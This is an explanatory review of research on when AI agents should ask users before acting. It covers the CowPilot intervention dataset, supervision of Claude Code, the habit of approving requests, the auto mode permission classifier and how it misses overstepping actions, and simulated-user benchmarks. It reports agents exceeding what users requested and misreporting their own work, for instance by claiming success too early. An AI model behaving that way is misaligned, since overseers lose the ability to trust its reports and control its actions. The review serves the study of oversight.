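Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people using CowPilot, a browser extension. In CowPilot, a language model proposes each click or keystroke and carries it out unless the user pauses it or takes over. Everyone did the same ten tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and ten tasks of their own choice. The resulting dataset, CowCorpus, covers 400 tasks, with 2,748 steps by the agent and 1,476 by people. (The published averages per task imply only about 500 human steps, so the larger figure may include actions such as pausing the agent.)

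People stepped in for three main reasons. Sometimes the agent made a mistake or kept repeating a useless action. Sometimes it went against a preference, which the user may not have mentioned. Several participants, for example, thought of naming a brand of toothpaste only after they saw what the agent was doing. Other times, captchas or awkward menus made a web page too hard for the agent. A few users also took over to prevent a mistake they might not be able to undo.

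Guo and colleagues measured how often each person intervened, how much of the work they did, how late they stepped in and whether they handed control back. They then had a clustering algorithm sort the participants into four groups:

- **Hands-off** users almost never intervened.
- **Hands-on** users intervened often and took turns with the agent.
- **Collaborative** users stepped in briefly, relatively early, and handed control back.
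- **Takeover** users stepped in rarely and late, and then tended to finish the task themselves.

With 20 people, the groups have five members on average, so a larger study might find different ones.

### A score that penalizes early warnings

In the prediction task, a model receives the steps so far, a screenshot, a text version of the page and the agent's proposed next action. It then answers whether the agent should ask the user or continue. The published results include only these answers, not probabilities, so they can't show whether the models are calibrated.

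The researchers also devised a timing score. For each real intervention, it is

score = σ(h − 0.2 × Σd²) / σ(1),

where h is 1 if the model predicted an intervention at exactly the right step and 0 if it didn't, and d is the number of steps by which a false alarm came before the intervention. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A prediction at the right step with no false alarms scores 1. If the model also raised a false alarm one step earlier, the score falls to 0.94, and if that false alarm came five steps earlier, it falls to 0.02.

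An earlier warning is usually more useful in a car, but here it counts as a false alarm, even though a question two steps before the user would have intervened might have prevented the mistake. The score also leaves out false alarms in tasks where the user never stepped in. The formula can't be quite what the researchers used, because a model that never asks would score σ(0)/σ(1), or 0.68, while the paper reports 0. They may have treated that case separately.

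### Eight interventions out of 37

The test set has 251 steps, and users intervened at 37 of them (14.7%). The counts below follow from the published rates. The last column assumes, as in earlier examples, that a missed intervention is seven times as bad as a needless question.

| Model | Interventions found | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 | Total penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 85.3% | 0 | 259 |
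| Always ask | 37 | 214 | 14.7% | 0.26 | 214 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12 | 55 | 68.1% | 0.23 | 230 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two examples and reasoning | 21 | 74 | 64.1% | 0.32 | 186 |
| Gemma 27B, untuned | 34 | 188 | 23.9% | 0.26 | 209 |
| Gemma 27B, fine-tuned on CowCorpus | 8 | 8 | 85.3% | 0.30 | 211 |

The fine-tuned Gemma model has the best timing score, 0.303, just ahead of Claude 4 Sonnet's 0.293. Gemma correctly predicted eight interventions and raised eight false alarms, so its accuracy is the same as that of a model that never predicts an intervention. It did learn something, because half of its warnings were right, compared with 15% for random warnings. But the test contained so few interventions that its true recall could be anywhere from about 10% to 38%.

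Guo and colleagues report that training improved accuracy by 61.4% to 63.4%. These are percentage points, and both models started very low. Untuned Gemma asked at almost nine out of ten steps. Untuned LLaVA found no interventions, and its published rates imply that it gave neither of the two permitted answers at about 197 steps. Training raised LLaVA's accuracy from 18.3% to 81.7%, which is still lower than a program that never asks would score. Replacing the untuned models with such a program would have raised accuracy by 61.4 points for Gemma and 67 points for LLaVA.

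The best model depends on how bad a miss is compared with a needless question. If a miss is between one and five times as bad, the fine-tuned Gemma has the lowest penalty in the table. If it is seven times as bad, the fine-tuned Gemma does about as well as asking every time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro does better.

The test was also easier than real use in some ways. The researchers left out the hands-off users, which raised the base rate of interventions. They split the data by task recording rather than by person, so the same people and the same ten standard tasks could appear in both training and testing. However, the general-purpose models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones might do better.

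Further training on each style of user improved predictions for the hands-on and collaborative groups. For the takeover group, which had only 11 interventions in the data, the model trained on hands-on users worked better than the one trained on the takeover group itself.

### The 36.8% gain in ratings

Guo and colleagues then built PlowPilot, which adds the predictor to CowPilot and prompts the user only when it predicts an intervention. Four of the original 20 participants and 12 new ones tried it. They rated PlowPilot on average 36.8% higher than the original group had rated CowPilot.

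Most of the people who rated PlowPilot had never used CowPilot, and the four who returned may have been the most enthusiastic. The researchers found no significant difference between the ratings of new and returning participants, but a test with only four people in one group can detect only large differences. For two of the six questions, they report only that the p-value was above 0.01, so it could still be below the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

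Agreement that the agent saved time rose by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale, from 4.05 to 5.25. Describing this as a 30% increase makes the gain look larger than it is.

Even if users did prefer PlowPilot, the reason may be that it prompted them less often, rather than that the predictor timed the prompts well. An agent that asked as often as PlowPilot but at random moments might have pleased them just as much. Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues included such a comparison in their robot study, and it would be easy to add here. It would also help to measure how many tasks ended correctly, since users can like an agent that seldom asks even when it buys the wrong thing.

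### How people supervise coding agents

Coding agents edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. According to notes on the study by jc-aiwiki, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval about 20% of the time, and those with 750 or more did so over 40% of the time. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns to about 9%. (A turn is everything the agent does in response to one message.)

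People who trust the agent more also interrupt it more. They tend to let it run, so they have to interrupt it to stop a bad action that a user who approves every action could simply refuse. The increase in interruptions therefore doesn't show that the agent got worse, but a predictor trained on new users' interruptions would underestimate how often experienced users interrupt.

Many interruptions don't correct a mistake. Darwin's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?*, a summary of the same study, reports that 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context, the most common reason, and 7% came from people who had enough help to continue alone. When Claude stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to CFA UK's *Measuring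 AI agent autonomy in practice*, a copy of the study's main findings.

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, which the researchers note is much less than Anthropic found in its own data. Users interrupted in 4.5% of turns. These programmers work on public projects and may not be typical. Anthropic's comparison also covers the hardest tasks, where an agent has more reason to ask.

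The SWE-chat users also pushed back after about 46% of turns, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The base rate of intervention is therefore about 50% if this pushback counts and 4.5% if it doesn't. A predictor that guessed at random would have an AUPRC of about 0.5 in the first case and 0.045 in the second.

Counting corrections in a chat log still misses some disagreements. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a programmer objected to what the agent had done. By design, they did not count cases in which the programmer silently discarded the work or fixed it by hand. Only 9% of the episodes had a visible resolution, and 91% of those resolutions required an explicit correction by the user. The log doesn't show how the other episodes ended. In 23% of all episodes,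 the agent had misreported its own work, for example by claiming success too early, and a user who believes such a report has no reason to step in.

### What an approval is worth

Claude Code can ask for permission before it takes certain actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents.

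An approval rate of 97% could simply mean that nearly all requests are harmless. To find out how carefully people check, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

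These figures allow a rough estimate of how much an approval reveals. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and people approve 97% of the safe requests and 86.4% of the dangerous ones. Among approved requests, the share that is dangerous is then

0.001 × 0.864 / (0.001 × 0.864 + 0.999 × 0.97) ≈ 0.00089,

or 0.89 in 1,000. The approval has barely changed the estimate. If people caught 90% of dangerous requests, the share would fall to about 0.1 in 1,000. A refusal is more informative, since it raises the share to 4.5 in 1,000, but even then nearly all refused requests would be safe ones that the user didn't want.

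Real users may be more careful than the testers, who weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. But they may also be less careful, because they may see hundreds of requests a day and the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them.

Approvals of finished code seem to be more informative, but may also become less so over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by agents. The approval rate rose from 28% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42% in the latest tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. The approval rate for changes written by people fell over the same months. The researchers suspect habit, much like drivers' complacency, but they did not measure code quality. If the agents improved, reviewers had good reason to approve more and comment less.

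This matters for agents that learn from approvals. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a coding agent that uses 13 features of an action, such as the size of the change and earlier refusals, to estimate whether it should check with the user. It updates the estimate after every decision. If a user has approved at least 90% of past requests, the agent also infers that they want fewer check-ins. The average Claude Code user would meet that threshold, even if they approved requests without reading them.

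Hedwig enforces fixed limits regardless of what it has learned, such as never writing to a protected folder. In a small test with 11 file changes and an invented cautious user, it asked six times and caught all four changes that a language model judge considered worth checking. Claude Code, given the same preferences as written instructions, caught two. With an invented permissive user, Hedwig asked four times, though the judge saw no need to ask at all. No real programmer took part, so the test doesn't show what Hedwig would learn from someone who approves out of habit.

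### Replacing the user with a classifier

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have started in *auto mode*, in which a classifier decides most permission requests. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. A fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage reasons about them and allows most of them. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another approach, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session it has to turn to the user.

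| | Safe actions blocked | Real overstepping actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cases tested | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, about 1% of the actions blocked by the first stage alone would be dangerous, compared with about 17% for the two stages together. That is still low, but Anthropic can accept it because a needless block usually leads only to a retry.

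The 17% miss rate is much less certain than the false alarm rate. It is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the test omits overstepping that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, for example because the user had approved something similar earlier. A classifier that judges individual actions can therefore also make mistakes by treating an approval as stronger evidence than it is.

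Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. It caught 800 that the tester had approved, while the testers caught only six that it had allowed. The developer Simon Willison accepts that this is better than constant approval requests but points out that 11% still got through. An outside benchmark with deliberately ambiguous tasks found far higher miss rates, partly because auto mode doesn't check file edits inside the project, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

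Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These rates don't give the risk per session, because Anthropic doesn't state how often sessions of each kind were flagged. If auto mode sessions were flagged more than 2.6 times as often, auto mode would have a higher overall rate of harm. Users also choose the mode themselves and may choose differently for risky work.

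A smaller experiment found no such advantage for automatic review. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. Approving each action blocked about six percentage points more of these seven than an automatic reviewer did, though the difference could be due to chance. People may have done better here than in Anthropic's study because they saw only 18 requests and had reason to refuse seven of them, while Anthropic's testers had to spot a single dangerous command among routine ones.

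Yan also tested a third design, in which participants set rules in advance for categories such as spending money or deleting things. It blocked the least. Participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and usually agreed when the agent asked. They had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through.

### What the user would do, or what the situation needs

Those 133 approvals might not all be mistakes. A user may be glad that the agent did something extra, and only the user can judge that. This is the best argument for predicting what the user would decide. For example, no general safety standard determines which brand of toothpaste an agent should buy.

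The model in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) predicted fairly well whether people would let an agent use particular personal data. It was right 66.9% of the time without data on a person's earlier choices, and adding one to four of those choices as examples improved this by 10.8%. Its high-confidence predictions were right 94.4% of the time. But the study also found that people grant agents more access than the agents need, and an accurate prediction reproduces this excess.

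The problem is worse for dangerous commands. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86.4% of them, so a system that predicted the testers' decisions perfectly would have let the same share through. Auto mode disagreed with the testers in 806 of 1,053 cases, so it would score badly as a predictor, but it blocked far more of the dangerous commands.

An agent should probably rely on the user's past choices for matters of taste, and on the likely consequences when an action could do lasting damage. These cases can be hard to tell apart. Deleting old files may be routine for one user and disastrous for another, and the agent can't tell which without knowing what the user intended.

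The value of asking the user depends on whether they read the question. Suppose a miss is seven times as bad as a needless question. By the threshold rule from the first section, if the user always catches the problem, the agent should ask whenever the risk exceeds 12.5%. If the user catches 13.6% of problems, the threshold rises to 51%, and if the user catches only 5%, it rises to 74%. When the risk is below the threshold, the agent may do better to choose a safer action than to go ahead, or to save the question for the plan, which users seem to read.

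### Scoring agents that ask

Developers can't test whether a new agent asks at the right moments by replaying users' messages from old sessions, because each message responds to what the old agent did. This is the same difficulty as simulating what a car would have done without a takeover, except that here the simulator has to imitate the person.

In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) use a language model to extract from a session what the user wanted, what they would accept and what led them to make each request. A simulated user then uses this information to respond to a new agent. They tested the simulated user on 89 sessions with two versions of an agent, one told to repeat the actions the real user had objected to and one told to avoid them. The agent that avoided them won 66.3% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean the simulated user couldn't tell the two apart. With the more scripted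 user from *SWE-Together* (2026), an earlier benchmark, the same agent won 55.6%. However, in 52% of replays, the new simulated user asked for extra work that the real user had never requested.

Kim and colleagues score an agent by the share of goals it meets, multiplied by

(messages from the real user + 1) / (messages from the simulated user + 1),

not counting the opening request. This rewards agents that need less steering, but it also penalizes useful questions. Suppose the real user sent three messages. An agent that asks one question, gets an answer and meets every goal scores 4/2 = 2. An agent that guesses wrong and needs one correction also scores 2, and one that guesses right scores 4. Under this score, guessing is at least as good as asking unless a wrong guess takes several messages to fix or leaves a goal unmet. *SWE-Together* avoids part of this problem by counting only corrections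 and expressions of doubt, with less weight on the latter.

An agent could also decide when to ask by estimating its own chance of success. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, reviewed 120 papers on such estimates and ran experiments with four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far.

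They also found that combining all steps can hide overconfidence late in a task. For example, suppose an agent states 80% confidence equally often early and late in its tasks. If 90% of the tasks succeed in the early cases but only 70% in the late ones, the average is 80% and the agent looks perfectly calibrated. It would still ask too rarely near the end, when less time remains to fix a mistake.

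Lin and colleagues argue that the important quantity is how much acting now would change the outcome. Even a calibrated chance of failure doesn't tell the agent this. If a website is down, the task will probably fail whatever the user replies, so a question achieves little. If the agent is about to choose between two flights, a question may be worthwhile even though either choice would complete the task. In tasks where mistakes are easy to undo, developers could measure the benefit of asking by withholding a random share of the agent's questions and comparing the results with those of tasks in which it asked.
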